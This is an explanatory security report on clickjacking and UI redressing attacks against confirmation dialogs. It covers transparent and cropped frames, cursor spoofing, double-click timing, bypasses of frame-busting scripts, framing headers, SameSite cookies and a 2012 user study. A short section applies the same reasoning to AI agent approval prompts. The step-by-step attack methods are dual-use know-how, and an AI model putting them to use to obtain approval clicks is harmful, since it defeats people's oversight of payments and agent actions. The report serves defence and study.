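# Clickjacking, tapjacking and UI redressing attacks on confirmation dialogs

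## What a click on a confirmation dialog is taken to prove

A confirmation dialog asks a person to allow or refuse a specific action before it happens. A bank's site shows one before it sends a transfer, and a phone shows one before an app can use the microphone. The software treats a click on "Allow" or "Pay" as evidence that a person saw the request and agreed to it. UI redressing is the general name for attacks that make this evidence unreliable by changing how a genuine interface looks or behaves, so that a person acts on it unknowingly. The attack is called clickjacking when the person uses a mouse or trackpad, usually on the web, and tapjacking when they use a touch screen.

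These attacks are possible because a click carries so little information. *UI Events* (2024), a W3C draft web standard, specifies that a browser responds to a click by notifying the clicked element and then carrying out any built-in behaviour the element has, such as submitting a form. The notification includes the kind of event, its target and a few other details, but not what the person was looking at, so whoever wrote the dialog has to assume that.

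### Which element gets the click

Programs on a computer share one screen, and sites often share one browser window. A web page can contain a frame, a region that displays another page, possibly from a different site. Advertisements and Like buttons often appear in frames. Both kinds of sharing produce overlays, which are windows or page elements drawn on top of another program's or site's interface. Most overlays are harmless, such as a menu that drops down over an advertisement.

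When several layers lie under the pointer, the W3C rule quoted by Orvell (2025) gives the click to the "topmost event target indicated by the pointer". In a W3C mailing-list discussion, Fraser (2010) compared finding this target to painting in reverse. The browser paints a page from back to front, but looks for the target from front to back.

The topmost window may be invisible, though. Microsoft's *Like the cake, WS_EX_TRANSPARENT is a lie* (2012), a post about Windows programming, separates two unrelated senses of "transparent". A window can be transparent to the eye, so that a person sees what lies beneath it, or transparent to clicks, so that they pass through to the window below. A click can therefore land on an invisible window or pass through one that looks solid.

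*Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) traces all clickjacking attacks to one cause, the attacker presenting a sensitive part of someone else's interface out of context. In one version, the attacker makes a framed page fully transparent and places it over a decoy button, so a person who tries to click the decoy clicks the framed page instead. In another, the attacker covers the framed page with an opaque picture that is set to ignore clicks, so the clicks land on the page behind it.

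Desktop systems choose which window receives a click somewhat differently. Microsoft's *Transparent windows in WPF*, as quoted by a contributor to the ReactOS mailing list, describes how Windows checks the mouse position against each window's rectangle and, for "layered" windows, also checks how transparent the window is at that point. Windows runs no application code during this check because the pointer has to respond quickly, so the program that owns a button cannot decide whether a click should reach it.

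### What the same-origin policy leaves open

Browsers separate sites by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. Under the same-origin policy, a page from one origin cannot read the data of a page from another, but this restriction does not prevent clickjacking.

A classroom demonstration by Aboukhadijeh, for a Stanford course on web security, shows how much control a page has over a frame that holds a page from another origin. The browser lets a script load a Stanford page in the frame and then point the frame at a different address, but it blocks the script from changing the framed page's background colour. The outer page can't alter the framed page, but it can set the frame's position, size and opacity and place other content on top of it. This is enough for clickjacking, because the attacker doesn't need to read the victim's copy of the page. Anyone with an account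 of their own can find out where the buttons are.

This gap comes from the design of the web, not from an oversight in one browser. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* gives the general rule that one origin may send information to another but not receive information from it. The page lists clickjacking among the dangers of allowing sending, but a ban would also rule out links between sites, without which there would be no web. Browsers also allow framing by default. Site owners who object have to send a framing restriction, as web.dev's *Same origin policy* advises. This restriction tells the browser which sites, if any, may display the page in a frame.

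A framed page is dangerous because it may load with the visitor already logged in. *Dealing with UI redress vulnerabilities inherent to the current web* (Zalewski, 2008) describes a malicious page that frames an application which recognises the visitor by cookies, the small pieces of data a browser stores for a site and sends back to it. The malicious page covers everything in the application except one button, such as "delete all items", and displays a false explanation of what the button is for. Sites could ask for a password before every action open to abuse, but Zalewski thought this very impractical for something as small as adding a friend or deleting an email, which is why so many actions require only a single click.

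Attackers use a real person's click because it gets past two obstacles that a scripted click faces. Scripts can generate click events, but W3C's *UI Events* classes these as "untrusted", and the same-origin policy keeps the attacker's script from reaching into the frame to deliver one.

### Six conditions behind one payment

Suppose a payment service shows a dialog that reads "Pay $12 to Green Street Books", with a Pay button and a Cancel button. A click on Pay is good evidence that a person agreed to that payment only if six conditions hold. Huang and colleagues identified three of them: display integrity, pointer integrity and temporal integrity. The other three, and the order of the six, are this report's additions.

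1. The prompt is genuine. If an attacker drew the dialog, it is a counterfeit prompt, made to look like the real one, and the card number typed into it goes to the attacker.

2. Display integrity: the person can see the whole dialog, unaltered, when they act on it. Huang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who frames a PayPal checkout and covers the recipient and the amount, leaving only the Pay button exposed. The person means to pay somebody, just not this recipient or this sum. Cropping the frame down to the button has the same effect.

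3. Pointer integrity: the cursor or touch feedback shows where the input will really land. The payment dialog might sit in plain view in a corner while the attacker's page hides the real cursor and draws a false one somewhere else. The person steers the false cursor to a "skip this ad" link and the real one presses Pay.

4. Temporal integrity: the dialog has been in place long enough for the person to notice it and decide. An attacker can ask for a double-click on some harmless button and bring up the payment dialog between the two clicks. People need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen, so the second click lands on Pay before they can stop it.

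5. Input authenticity: the click or tap came from the person and not from software. Malicious software on the computer, or a tool built to operate programs automatically, could press Pay with nobody in the room.

6. The description matches the action. The dialog reads "$12", and the button authorises $12 every month. Nobody has tampered with the screen or the mouse. The text is wrong, perhaps because the shop supplied it.

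An attack needs to break only one of the six conditions. In the double-click case, the dialog is genuine and fully visible, and the cursor is shown in its true position, but the click still proves nothing. Even when all six conditions hold, a tired person can press Pay without reading a word. Together, the conditions establish only that a person had a fair chance to see an accurate request and then pressed yes. That is less than informed consent, but it is about as much as software can check.

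### Where UI redressing begins and ends

UI redressing attacks breach display, pointer or temporal integrity. The dialog and the click are real, and the dialog's wording is accurate, but the person isn't able to take it in. The payment service's server receives what looks like an ordinary customer's payment. People confuse three related kinds of attack with UI redressing.

Phishing relies on a counterfeit page, while clickjacking uses the real one. Whether that difference mattered was disputed in a 2002 bug report for the Mozilla browser, *iframe content background defaults to transparent*, in which Jesse Ruderman complained that framed pages let the page behind them show through. The developer assigned to the bug answered that transparency added no new risk, because an attacker could always mock up a look-alike page. Ruderman replied that a click inside a real Amazon frame uses the visitor's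 real Amazon login and could buy a book or send money. To do the same with a look-alike page, an attacker would first have to trick the visitor into giving up a password.

The same developer also argued that elements on top of a frame are more dangerous than elements underneath it, because those on top intercept mouse events and those underneath never receive them. This describes click routing correctly, but it assumes that the attacker wants to intercept the click. In clickjacking, the attacker wants the framed page to receive the click, so a decoy underneath the frame suits the attack because it doesn't intercept anything.

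Cross-site request forgery bypasses the dialog. The attacker's page makes the browser send a request such as "buy this laptop" straight to the shop, and the browser may attach the visitor's cookies. Shops defend themselves with a token, a secret value that they place in their own page and expect back with each order. The same-origin policy prevents the attacker's page from reading the token, so it cannot forge a complete request. Clickjacking gets around this defence because the order comes from the shop's own page, token included. Microsoft's *IE8 Security Part VII*, a post about defences in the Internet Explorer 8 browser, gives the example of a mock shop that offers one-click purchases. A malicious site frames the shop and covers the picture of the laptop with a picture of a cat, so that a visitor who clicks buys the laptop.

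UI redressing is hardest to distinguish from persuasion. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who surrounds a Facebook Like button with pictures from a charity, so that the visitor believes the click supports the charity when it endorses the attacker's site. They class this as social engineering and leave it outside their defence, because the button is unaltered and the visitor intends to press it. In one of Ruderman's examples, the attacker frames an Amazon donation box and adds a line promising $5 off a later purchase to anyone who donates $5. If the line shows through the frame's transparent background, it looks like Amazon's own text, and display integrity has failed. The same lie outside the frame would be persuasion, though it would deceive the visitor just as much. The distinction is still useful because a browser could in principle detect the altered dialog, but it cannot check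 whether the rest of the page is true.

### From a bug report to a name

Ruderman filed the transparency report in June 2002, and a tester reproduced a companion bug on a Mozilla build dated 30 June 2002. Mozilla closed the original report as invalid and later changed the label to "won't fix". Ruderman also found that Amazon's donation box was an image, not a frame, which weakened the Amazon example.

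The subject resurfaced in 2008, when the security researchers Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman named it clickjacking. They had planned a full talk for a conference in New York but withdrew it on 15 September at Adobe's request, according to Dark Reading's *Disclosure of major new web clickjacking threat gets deferred* (2008). They gave a partial version instead, and its recording, Grossman and Hansen's *New Zero-Day Browser Exploits* (2008), is dated 24 September. Zalewski's message about "UI redress" followed a day later. In an interview on 3 October, published as CGISecurity's *Jeremiah Grossman provides more details on clickjacking attack* (2008), Grossman said that he and Hansen had come upon the technique about a year and a half earlier and had recently heard that browser makers had known of it since 2002.

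The demonstration people remember, *Malicious camera spying using ClickJacking* (Aharonovsky, 2008), appeared on 7 October. It presented a small browser game in which some clicks were ordinary moves and others changed the settings of Adobe's Flash Player, a plug-in then common for video and games, to let a stranger use the user's camera and microphone. Whenever the attack needed a click, the game's content moved behind a frame that held the settings page.

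The game attacked Flash's Settings Manager, an ordinary web page where users could change camera and microphone permissions. Accounts of this episode often refer instead to the Flash webcam dialog, and Adobe's first notice, in the copy that ferg posted to a security mailing list, said that the problem affected the "microphone and camera access dialog". But Aharonovsky had found that this pop-up dialog did a good job of disabling itself when a page interfered with its visibility. The Settings Manager had no such protection. Adobe (2008) issued its advisory on the day of the demonstration, rated the issue critical, and added details of a fix on 15 October.

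Hansen told ITBusiness.ca that week that applications with a "Confirm" button or any other single-click action would now be more vulnerable, but insisted that this was not the end of the world. Both points held up over the next few years. By 2012, Huang and colleagues could cite many published demonstrations, including stolen webcam access and forged votes, but only two kinds of widespread attack in the wild. These hijacked Twitter's Tweet button and Facebook's Like button to spread links.

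### Agent approval prompts

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file, sending an email or pressing a button on a website, and the surrounding software carries them out. Before some of these actions, the software may stop and show an agent approval prompt, a confirmation dialog that asks a person to allow the agent's next action. The prompt might appear in a terminal, a code editor or a browser panel, and it typically names the action and offers a way to allow or refuse it. The software then treats a click on "Allow" as evidence of the same thing that the payment service takes a click on "Pay" to show, and this inference depends on the same six conditions.

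## Hidden frames and the headers that forbid framing

On the web, attackers usually breach display integrity by loading the dialog's page in a frame and then making the frame transparent, covering part of it, or cropping it to a single button. The three methods differ only slightly, as the $12 payment to Green Street Books shows.

### One click, three disguises

Suppose the payment dialog is a page 400 pixels wide and 300 pixels tall, with positions measured across and then down from its top left corner. The Pay button fills the rectangle from (260, 230) to (360, 270). The payee and the amount are in a strip between 60 and 140 pixels from the top.

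The attacker's page shows a video with a Play button that runs from (500, 400) to (600, 440), the same size as the Pay button. To line up the two buttons, the attacker subtracts the Pay button's top left corner within the frame, (260, 230), from the Play button's top left corner on the page, (500, 400). The frame's top left corner therefore goes at (240, 170). The attacker stacks the frame above the video and sets the frame's opacity to zero.

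The visitor sees a video and clicks the middle of Play, at (550, 420). The invisible frame is still the top layer, so it receives the click. The browser converts the position into the frame's own coordinates, (310, 250), which is the middle of Pay.

For a partial overlay, the attacker can leave the frame in place and make it opaque again. The attacker then covers the real payee and amount with a strip from (240, 230) to (640, 310), which might read "Pay $1 to Riverside Animal Shelter". The same click at (550, 420) lands on a Pay button that the visitor can see and means to press. This version may be harder to dispute, since the visitor will remember agreeing to pay somebody.

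To crop the frame, the attacker shows it through an opening 100 pixels wide and 40 pixels tall, just large enough for the button, and writes something else around the opening. Huang and colleagues describe an extreme version in which the attacker shows the target page through many one-pixel openings and arranges those pixels into a clickable picture, leaving nothing of the original dialog recognisable.

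The attack depends on knowing where the Pay button is. A payment service could move the button each time the dialog loads, but Huang and colleagues did not consider this defense robust, because an attacker can keep the visitor clicking until one click lands on it.

### What attackers have hidden

In Likejacking, the hidden target is Facebook's Like button, typically placed over a button such as "claim your free iPad". The click posts a story to the visitor's friends saying that the visitor likes the attacker's site. Some of them follow the link and click too. A single Like is worth very little, so the attack is profitable only because it spreads.

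Approval pages for OAuth are a more serious target. The OAuth protocol lets a person share private data held by one site, such as photos or contacts, with another site without handing over a password. The approval page is a confirmation dialog that asks whether to allow the access. Huang and colleagues cite a demonstration in which attackers hijacked the button on such a page and took the user's private data. Website Spec's *Clickjacking protection (frame-ancestors / X-Frame-Options)*, a 2026 guide for site owners, ranks login and OAuth screens as the most valuable pages to clickjack.

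Huang and colleagues also list demonstrations that upload a person's private files or reveal their location. An early specification draft from the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, gives an online shop's "confirm purchase" page as an example.

New flaws of this kind still appear. GCVE's catalogue page *CWE-1021* lists 492 vulnerabilities in software that fails to restrict frames or interface layers properly. One, in the administration pages of the online shop software EC-CUBE, could cause a logged-in administrator who visited a malicious page to carry out operations unintentionally. Another is a clickjacking flaw in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla fixed in August 2026. The page counts reported flaws, including some on Android, and doesn't measure how often attackers exploit them.

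### Frame-busting scripts

All three methods need a frame, so the obvious defence is to keep the page out of one. Site owners first tried to do this with a short frame-busting script in the page they wanted to protect. The script checks whether its page is the top-level page, meaning the one whose address appears in the address bar. If it isn't, the script loads the protected page in the whole window, replacing the attacker's page.

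Rydstedt, Bursztein and colleagues (2010), in *Busting Frame Busting*, looked for frame-busting scripts on the 500 most popular sites. They used a browser emulator to load pages in frames and find the code that reacted. Only 14% of the 500 sites had such scripts, compared with 37% of the top 100 and 60% of the top 10. The scripts averaged 3.5 lines, and the researchers found a way around every one.

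The scripts were weak because they ran inside a window that the attacker's page already controlled. To protect the visitor, a script had to run and then move the window, and attackers could interfere with both steps.

Browsers offered several ways to stop the frame-busting script from running. The `sandbox` attribute, new at the time, lets a page switch off scripts in a frame that it embeds. The framed page still receives the visitor's cookies, so it loads logged in but without its defence. Attackers could also exploit browser filters against cross-site scripting, an attack that inserts a script into a site's page through the web address. Chrome's filter disabled scripts that appeared in both the address and the page, so an attacker could copy the frame-busting code into the address to disable it and leave the rest of the page working.

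If the script did run, the attacker's page could cancel the move. Browsers let a page show a confirmation dialog before the visitor leaves it. A malicious page that had framed PayPal could display "Do you want to exit PayPal?", and a visitor who said no would stop PayPal from breaking out of the frame. The malicious page could also cancel the move without any response from the visitor, by repeatedly sending requests to an address that returns no content until the original request was cancelled.

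Many scripts also contained mistakes. US Bank's script allowed framing by any domain whose name contained "usbank", including those of a Norwegian bank (husbanken.no) and a Russian one (rusbank.org). MySpace deliberately allowed Google Images to frame its profiles, but Google Images didn't stop other sites from framing it, so an attacker could frame Google Images and have it frame MySpace. Among the sites with frame-busting scripts, Rydstedt and colleagues found only one that also protected its mobile version, although many sites used the same login for both versions.

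When another site framed a Facebook profile page, Facebook covered the page with a dark, half-transparent layer, and a click anywhere on the layer broke out of the frame. The researchers got around this defence because the layer was only 9,999 pixels wide and Facebook centred its content. They made the frame 21,800 pixels wide and scrolled to the middle, where the layer didn't cover the content.

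Rydstedt and colleagues proposed hiding the page by default and having a script reveal it only after confirming that the page is not framed. If an attacker disables the script, the page stays blank. It also stays blank for visitors who browse with scripts turned off. The researchers did not claim to have proved the approach secure, and recommended it only until browsers and sites had adopted something better.

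### X-Frame-Options

The better defence is a header, a line of instructions that a server sends with a page. The browser applies the header's framing restriction before it displays the page, so an attacker cannot defeat it by disabling a script or stopping the page from leaving the frame. Microsoft introduced the first such header, X-Frame-Options, in Internet Explorer 8, and many other browser makers adopted it in 2009 and 2010. Sites were slower to adopt it, and Rydstedt and colleagues found it on three of the 500 sites they examined.

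The header has two valid values today. `DENY` forbids all framing, and `SAMEORIGIN` allows it only by pages from the same origin. A third value, `ALLOW-FROM`, was meant to let a site name one partner, but browsers never supported it consistently. WHATWG's *Document lifecycle*, the part of the HTML standard that now defines the header, rules it out and sets down what browsers should do with values that are wrong or contradictory:

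| What the site sends | Who can frame the page |
|---|---|
| `DENY` | Nobody |
| `SAMEORIGIN` | Pages from the same origin |
| `ALLOW-FROM` with a partner's address | Anybody |
| One unrecognised value | Anybody |
| `SAMEORIGIN` and `DENY` together | Nobody |
| `SAMEORIGIN` and an unrecognised value together | Nobody |

The third and fourth rows are the dangerous ones because a site owner who misspells `DENY`, or who follows an old tutorial and names a trusted partner, gets no protection and sees no sign of the problem on the page.

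According to Mozilla's *Bug 846978*, Firefox once enforced `SAMEORIGIN` by comparing the framed page only with the top-level page, ignoring any pages in between. Suppose a bank's home page carries an advertisement in a frame, and the advertisement frames the bank's transfer page. The check passes because the top-level page belongs to the bank, even though the advertiser's page directly surrounds the transfer page and can hide it.

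### The frame-ancestors directive

The newer restriction, `frame-ancestors`, is one instruction, or directive, within a larger header called Content Security Policy (CSP). It takes a list of permitted sites, and the browser checks that list against every page above the frame. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2016) sets out the procedure:

1. If the page is not loading in a frame, allow it.
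2. Otherwise, collect its ancestors: the page that contains the frame, the page that contains that one, and so on up to the top-level page.
3. Compare the origin of each ancestor with the list.
4. If even one ancestor fails to match, block the page.

A page's ancestors are the pages that embed it, either directly or through other frames. In an early Mozilla specification, if page A embeds B and B embeds C, then A and B are both ancestors of C. If A embeds B and C side by side, B is not an ancestor of C.

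Suppose the payment service lets only Green Street Books frame its payment dialog. When the shop frames the dialog, the dialog's only ancestor is on the list, so the dialog loads. When an attacker frames the shop's checkout, which contains the dialog, the attacker's page becomes a second ancestor. That page is not on the list, so the browser blocks the dialog. Such a list would have let MySpace trust Google Images without trusting every site that framed Google Images.

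The list can contain `'none'`, `'self'` for the page's own origin, or named hosts. Under the current draft of W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3*, `*.example.com` matches `www.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, and an entry that begins with `http:` also allows the `https:` version of the same address. If the list contains both `'none'` and an address, the browser ignores the `'none'`.

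Two other mistakes leave a page with no framing restriction. The first is relying on `default-src`, the CSP setting that provides a default for many directives a site has left out. According to MDN's reference page *Content-Security-Policy*, it does not cover `frame-ancestors`, so a site can set `default-src 'none'`, which looks like the strictest policy possible, and anybody can still frame it. The second is putting `frame-ancestors` in a `<meta>` tag, where browsers ignore it, although some other parts of CSP work there.

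When a site sends both headers, the browser ignores X-Frame-Options if the `frame-ancestors` policy is enforced. A report-only policy, which logs violations without blocking anything, doesn't have this effect, according to the steps of the HTML standard reproduced in a browser source file on remotebranch.eu. Sending both headers can therefore weaken a site's protection. If a site sends `DENY` with `frame-ancestors https:`, the browser ignores `DENY` and lets any site with an HTTPS address frame the page. Website Spec calls this `frame-ancestors` setting "barely better than nothing".

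The usual advice is still to send both X-Frame-Options and `frame-ancestors`, because very old browsers support only X-Frame-Options. According to MDN, all the main browsers have supported `frame-ancestors` since January 2018.

Browsers have sometimes interpreted the same policy differently. Until version 116, Firefox handled contradictory X-Frame-Options values differently from Chrome and Safari, according to Mozilla's *Align X-Frame-Options processing with the spec/WebKit/Blink*. Browsers also differed on `frame-ancestors` lists that name a folder on a site, such as `https://partner.example/abc/`, according to Mozilla's *CSP frame-ancestors incorrectly ignores the path component*. Firefox ignored the folder and loaded the frame. Chromium (the open-source code on which Chrome is built) and Safari blocked it even when the framing page was in that folder. They were following the written procedure,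 which compares the entry with an origin, and an origin contains no folder. A developer who tested only in Firefox would not notice that the other browsers blocked the frame.

### Cookies that stay out of frames

A second line of defence lets the page load but removes the login that makes a framed page worth attacking. A site can give each cookie a `SameSite` setting that controls when the browser sends it:

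- `Strict`: only with requests that start from the same site.
- `Lax`: also when the visitor follows a link from another site, so that the destination opens in the main window.
- `None`: with requests from any site, including those that load a frame.

If the payment service sets the `SameSite` attribute of its login cookie to `Strict` or `Lax`, the browser leaves the cookie out when the attacker's page loads the dialog in a frame. The service then treats the request as logged out and returns a login form, or nothing useful. The attacker can still line up a transparent frame over a Play button, but the frame contains no payment to confirm.

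A "site" here is broader than an "origin". It is only the registrable domain, such as `example.com`, according to *Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's yearly survey of the web. A page at `blog.example.com` therefore counts as the same site as `pay.example.com`. An attacker who takes over the blog can frame the payment page with the visitor's cookies included, even if those cookies are `Strict`.

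Some sites also need their logins to work inside other sites' frames, so they choose `None`. According to the introduction to HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* (2025), 11% of sites' own cookies on desktop have that setting. Brave, Safari and Firefox block or limit cookies in other sites' frames regardless of the setting, but Google decided in 2025 to keep supporting them in Chrome. For most Chrome users, a login cookie marked `None` therefore still works inside an attacker's frame.

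Website Spec recommends `SameSite` cookies in addition to framing restrictions. Using both makes sense because the two defences fail in different circumstances. The framing header helps against an attacker on a neighbouring subdomain, provided that subdomain isn't on the list of sites allowed to frame the page. The cookie setting helps when somebody forgets the header on one page.

### How many sites forbid framing

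HTTP Archive's 2025 survey found X-Frame-Options on about 35% of sites. It found CSP headers of any kind on 21.9%, up from 18.5% a year earlier. A little over half of those headers included `frame-ancestors`, the newer way to restrict framing, so very roughly 11 or 12% of sites use it.

Kopriva (2026), in *How has use of framing protection security headers changed*, used a different sample, the million most popular domains, and repeated a count from 2023. The share with either restriction had doubled:

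| Sample | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 domains | 27.1% | 23.1% |
| Top 100,000 domains | 20.6% | 37.4% |
| Top 1 million domains | 14.4% | 29.7% |

Kopriva suspects that the fall among the top thousand reflects a change in the list itself. More of those domains now belong to infrastructure that serves no ordinary web pages and so does not need to send the headers. In the full million, `frame-ancestors` alone rose from 1.9% to 7.1%.

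Some future growth will probably come from shared software, because a developer can change a default once for many sites. WordPress already had a function that sent X-Frame-Options, and *Changeset 60657* (SergeyBiryukov, 2025) made it send `frame-ancestors` as well.

Some sites in these counts don't get the intended protection. HTTP Archive found that about 0.7% of X-Frame-Options headers had the invalid value `ALLOWALL`, which permits all framing. Others still used `ALLOW-FROM`. Another 5,564 pages, almost 600 more than the year before, put X-Frame-Options in a `<meta>` tag, where browsers ignore it.

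Kopriva's script made a single connection to each domain, and HTTP Archive's crawler does not log in to sites, so neither survey is likely to reach the dialogs that approve payments or delete accounts, which usually sit behind a login. Rydstedt and colleagues found in 2010 that many sites left their front pages open to framing and protected only the login or password-reset page. A survey of front pages can therefore count a site as unprotected when its sensitive pages are protected, or as protected when its payment dialog is not. The figures are good evidence that adoption is rising, but weak evidence of what share of dialogs can still be framed.

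### The PLANKA dispute

People can disagree about whether a missing header is a vulnerability. NIST's *CVE-2025-65922 Detail*, published in January 2026, reports that version 2.0.0 of PLANKA, a project and task management application, sent neither X-Frame-Options nor `frame-ancestors`, so a malicious site could frame it. The supplier disputed the report, and NIST, the US agency that runs the vulnerability database, marks it as disputed.

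The supplier's main argument was that PLANKA's cookies are `SameSite=Strict`. A framed copy therefore has no logged-in session, so a hidden click can't change anything. The record is consistent with this, as it describes no unintended changes to projects or tasks. The severity score in GCVE's copy of the advisory likewise includes no loss of integrity and a low loss of confidentiality. EC-CUBE's score does include a loss of integrity, because that attack uses the administrator's live login.

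The remaining attack is phishing. The record describes an attacker who frames the real PLANKA and lays a fake form over it, where the visitor types a password. The supplier answered that an attacker could do the same with an entirely fake login page, and that "embedding the legitimate page adds no risk". In 2002, Ruderman answered almost the same argument by saying that the visitor is really logged in inside a real frame, but PLANKA's `Strict` cookies prevent that.

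"No risk" is still a slight overstatement. Kopriva describes a common technique called overlay phishing, in which the attacker loads the official website of the victim's company in a full-screen frame and puts a fake login prompt on top. The attacker doesn't have to copy anything, and the background is always up to date. If the site forbade framing, the fake prompt would appear over a browser error message, which should make most people suspicious. The frame makes the fake prompt easier to produce and somewhat more convincing, though a patient attacker could manage without it.

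The supplier also said that the cookies prevent authentication in "cross-origin contexts", but they do so only between different sites. If a company runs PLANKA on one subdomain and an attacker gains control of another, the browser will send the cookies, because the two subdomains have different origins but belong to the same site.

The supplier has the stronger argument about whether a hidden click could approve something in PLANKA, except in the case of a hostile subdomain. The report is right that the missing header left PLANKA exposed, but the exposure was fairly small. Kopriva notes that for most applications the fix is a single line of server configuration.

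### Dialogs that a header cannot protect

Some interfaces, such as Facebook's Like button, are useful only if other sites can embed them in frames. Huang and colleagues observe that Facebook would have to list much of the web as permitted ancestors. Facebook instead asked for confirmation when a Like came from a domain on its blacklist. This adds a second click, but an attacker who times a double-click well can get the visitor to make both clicks.

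Login pages can have the same conflict. Auth0, a company that provides login pages for other businesses, always forbids framing of its newer login page. On the older one, customers have to opt in to the headers that forbid it, because some of them display the page in a frame and the headers would break it. When a site permits a partner to frame its page, the headers restrict only who may frame it, so the partner, or somebody who has broken into the partner's site, can still cover the amount and leave the Pay button exposed.

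A dialog in its own pop-up window has no ancestor frames to check. Chromium's *ancestor throttle*, the code that enforces these restrictions, allows any top-level page without checking the headers. The browser also sends `Lax` cookies when it opens the pop-up, so the visitor arrives logged in. An attacker can't make the window transparent, but can cover part of it with another pop-up or bring it up just as the visitor is about to click.

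Browser extensions can insert buttons and menus into whatever page is open. An inserted menu becomes part of that page rather than loading as a separate one, so it has no header of its own and the browser has no frame to block.

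## Fake cursors and dialogs that appear mid-click

A framing restriction controls which pages can embed a dialog. It doesn't ensure that the cursor is where it appears to be (pointer integrity) or that the dialog has been visible long enough for the visitor to react (temporal integrity). An attacker can violate either condition without using a frame, even when the whole dialog is visible.

### Cursor spoofing and keyboard focus

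A page can change how the cursor looks while it is over that page. A text editor, for example, might use one shape for editing and another for menus. Cursor spoofing, the false-cursor trick from the payment example, uses this feature to hide the real cursor.

Huang and colleagues aimed their version at Flash Player's webcam dialog, which was uncovered in the bottom right of the attack page. Flash drew the dialog itself, without a frame, so framing headers didn't apply. A loud video advertisement played, with a "skip this ad" link well above the dialog. As the visitor moved the mouse, the false cursor drifted away from the hidden real one, so when the false cursor reached the link, the real one was over "Allow".

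The keyboard's equivalent of the mouse pointer is the blinking text cursor, which marks the element that has keyboard focus and will receive the next keystroke. In strokejacking, an attacker asks the visitor to type into a text box and briefly moves the focus to a hidden frame, so that a few keystrokes go to another site. Flaws in the major browsers made this possible. A framing restriction stops this version of the attack because the target has to be in a frame.

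### The switch between two clicks

To breach temporal integrity, an attacker must know roughly when and where the next click will come. The attacker can wait until the pointer hovers over a decoy, or set up a game that keeps the visitor clicking. Asking for a double-click is simpler, because the first click shows when and where the second will come.

Huang and colleagues used a double-click to attack Google's OAuth approval page, which Google protected with X-Frame-Options. After the visitor's first click on a decoy, the attack page opens the approval page in a pop-up window, with "Allow" under the pointer for the second click. The attacker can then read the visitor's email.

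This resembles a software fault in which a program checks a file and someone swaps the file before the program uses it, except that here a person does the checking.

### The 2012 user study

Huang and colleagues tested these attacks on people in February 2012. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and offered 25 cents for about a minute's work. The site showed no connection to their institution, so that the affiliation wouldn't affect participants' trust, and the buttons were harmless copies.

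The researchers recruited 3,521 people and randomly assigned each to one of 27 groups, which differed in the attack and the defence. They excluded 370 people who had taken part before and 1,087 whose task required a Facebook login that the researchers couldn't confirm, leaving 2,064 for the analysis.

Ten groups saw the webcam dialog and the advertisement:

| What the group faced | Pressed "Allow" |
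|---|---|
| No attack | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| No trick, but an instruction to press "Allow" to skip the ad | 6 of 73 (8%) |
| Cursor spoofing | 31 of 72 (43%) |
| Cursor spoofing, with the real cursor kept visible | 12 of 72 (17%) |
| Cursor spoofing, with the screen freezing at the dialog's edge | 11 of 70 (16%) |
| The same, freezing 10 pixels before the edge | 9 of 72 (13%) |
| The same, freezing 20 pixels before the edge | 3 of 72 (4%) |

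The paper rounds percentages down, so it prints 5% for the first group. The 43% probably understates how well the attack works, because many people never tried to skip the ad. In the group with no attack, only 35 of 68 tried. If the same share tried in the attacked group, about 84% of those who tried pressed "Allow". The researchers suspected that some people didn't try because they felt guilty about skipping a charity's video.

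Keeping the real cursor visible helped less than one might expect, because the attacker can still draw a second cursor and some people follow it. With freezing, the browser halts everything outside the dialog, including the video and the false cursor, when the real cursor comes near. The only movement left is where the click will land. The freeze has to start before the cursor reaches the dialog because someone who has already begun to click can't use the warning. Adding muted sound or a darkened page to freezing gave attack success rates between 3% and 4%, too close to the 4% from freezing alone to show any benefit in groups of that size.

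Freezing protected the camera, but the page didn't work for the visitor. With the 20-pixel margin, nobody managed to click the skip link, and 63 of the 72 people sat through the whole advertisement.

The double-click attack succeeded against 43 of 90 people (48%, which the paper prints as 47%). Many of the rest escaped because the pop-up loaded slowly. It took more than half a second to appear for 31 of the 46 people who timed out. An attacker could avoid this delay by loading the pop-up beforehand and hiding it behind other windows.

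Two defences stopped almost all of these attacks. The first was an activation delay, where the browser ignores clicks on a dialog until it has been fully visible for a set time. The attack still worked on 2 of 91 people with a 250-millisecond delay, and on 1 of 89 with a 500-millisecond delay. The second was pointer re-entry. If a dialog appears under the pointer, the browser ignores clicks on it until the person moves the pointer out of the dialog and back in. None of the 88 people with this defence approved the access.

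The gap between one or two victims and none is too small to rank the two defences. Huang and colleagues preferred re-entry because an attacker can't defeat it by waiting. They imagined a page that claims to test how steady the visitor's hand is by asking them to move the mouse to a certain spot, close their eyes, and press the button after five seconds. Any tolerable delay would have run out by then, but the pointer would not have moved.

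Random assignment makes the comparisons between groups trustworthy, but the raw success rates are less trustworthy because the participants were mostly young (84% were under 35) and the researchers had paid them to follow instructions on a screen.

### The whack-a-mole game

The third attack used a game in which players clicked buttons at random places as fast as they could, with a $100 prize for performance. Eventually one of the buttons was a Facebook Like button. In some groups, the attacker swapped in the Like button just before an expected click or added a fake cursor.

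In one group, the Like button appeared as the game's next target, fully visible and with the real cursor, and 83 of 84 players clicked it. In a version with the webcam "Allow" button, 69 of 71 did. Earlier buttons in the game had carried smiley faces or words such as "great" and "awesome" to teach players that labels meant nothing. The result surprised the researchers, since clickjacking could hardly have raised the click rate further.

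In Huang and colleagues' logs, many players noticed the Like button, moved the mouse around it for several seconds, and then clicked it anyway, perhaps to finish sooner. These clicks complicated the measurements, because no clickjacking defence could or should prevent them. To exclude them, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the player clicked the first time the pointer entered the button, which they called success "on first mouseover".

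The combined defence in the table below consists of pointer re-entry, a 500-millisecond activation delay and freezing. Padding is blank space around the button that makes the freeze begin earlier. An entry delay ignores clicks for a set time after the pointer enters the button.

| Version of the game | Clicked Like at all | Clicked on first mouseover |
|---|---|---|
| No clickjacking | 83 of 84 (99%) | Not given |
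| Timed switch | 80 of 84 (95%) | 80 of 84 (95%) |
| Timed switch and false cursor | 83 of 84 (99%) | 78 of 84 (93%) |
| Combined defence, no padding | 76 of 77 (99%) | 42 of 77 (55%) |
| Combined defence, 20 pixels of padding | 51 of 73 (70%) | 12 of 73 (16%) |
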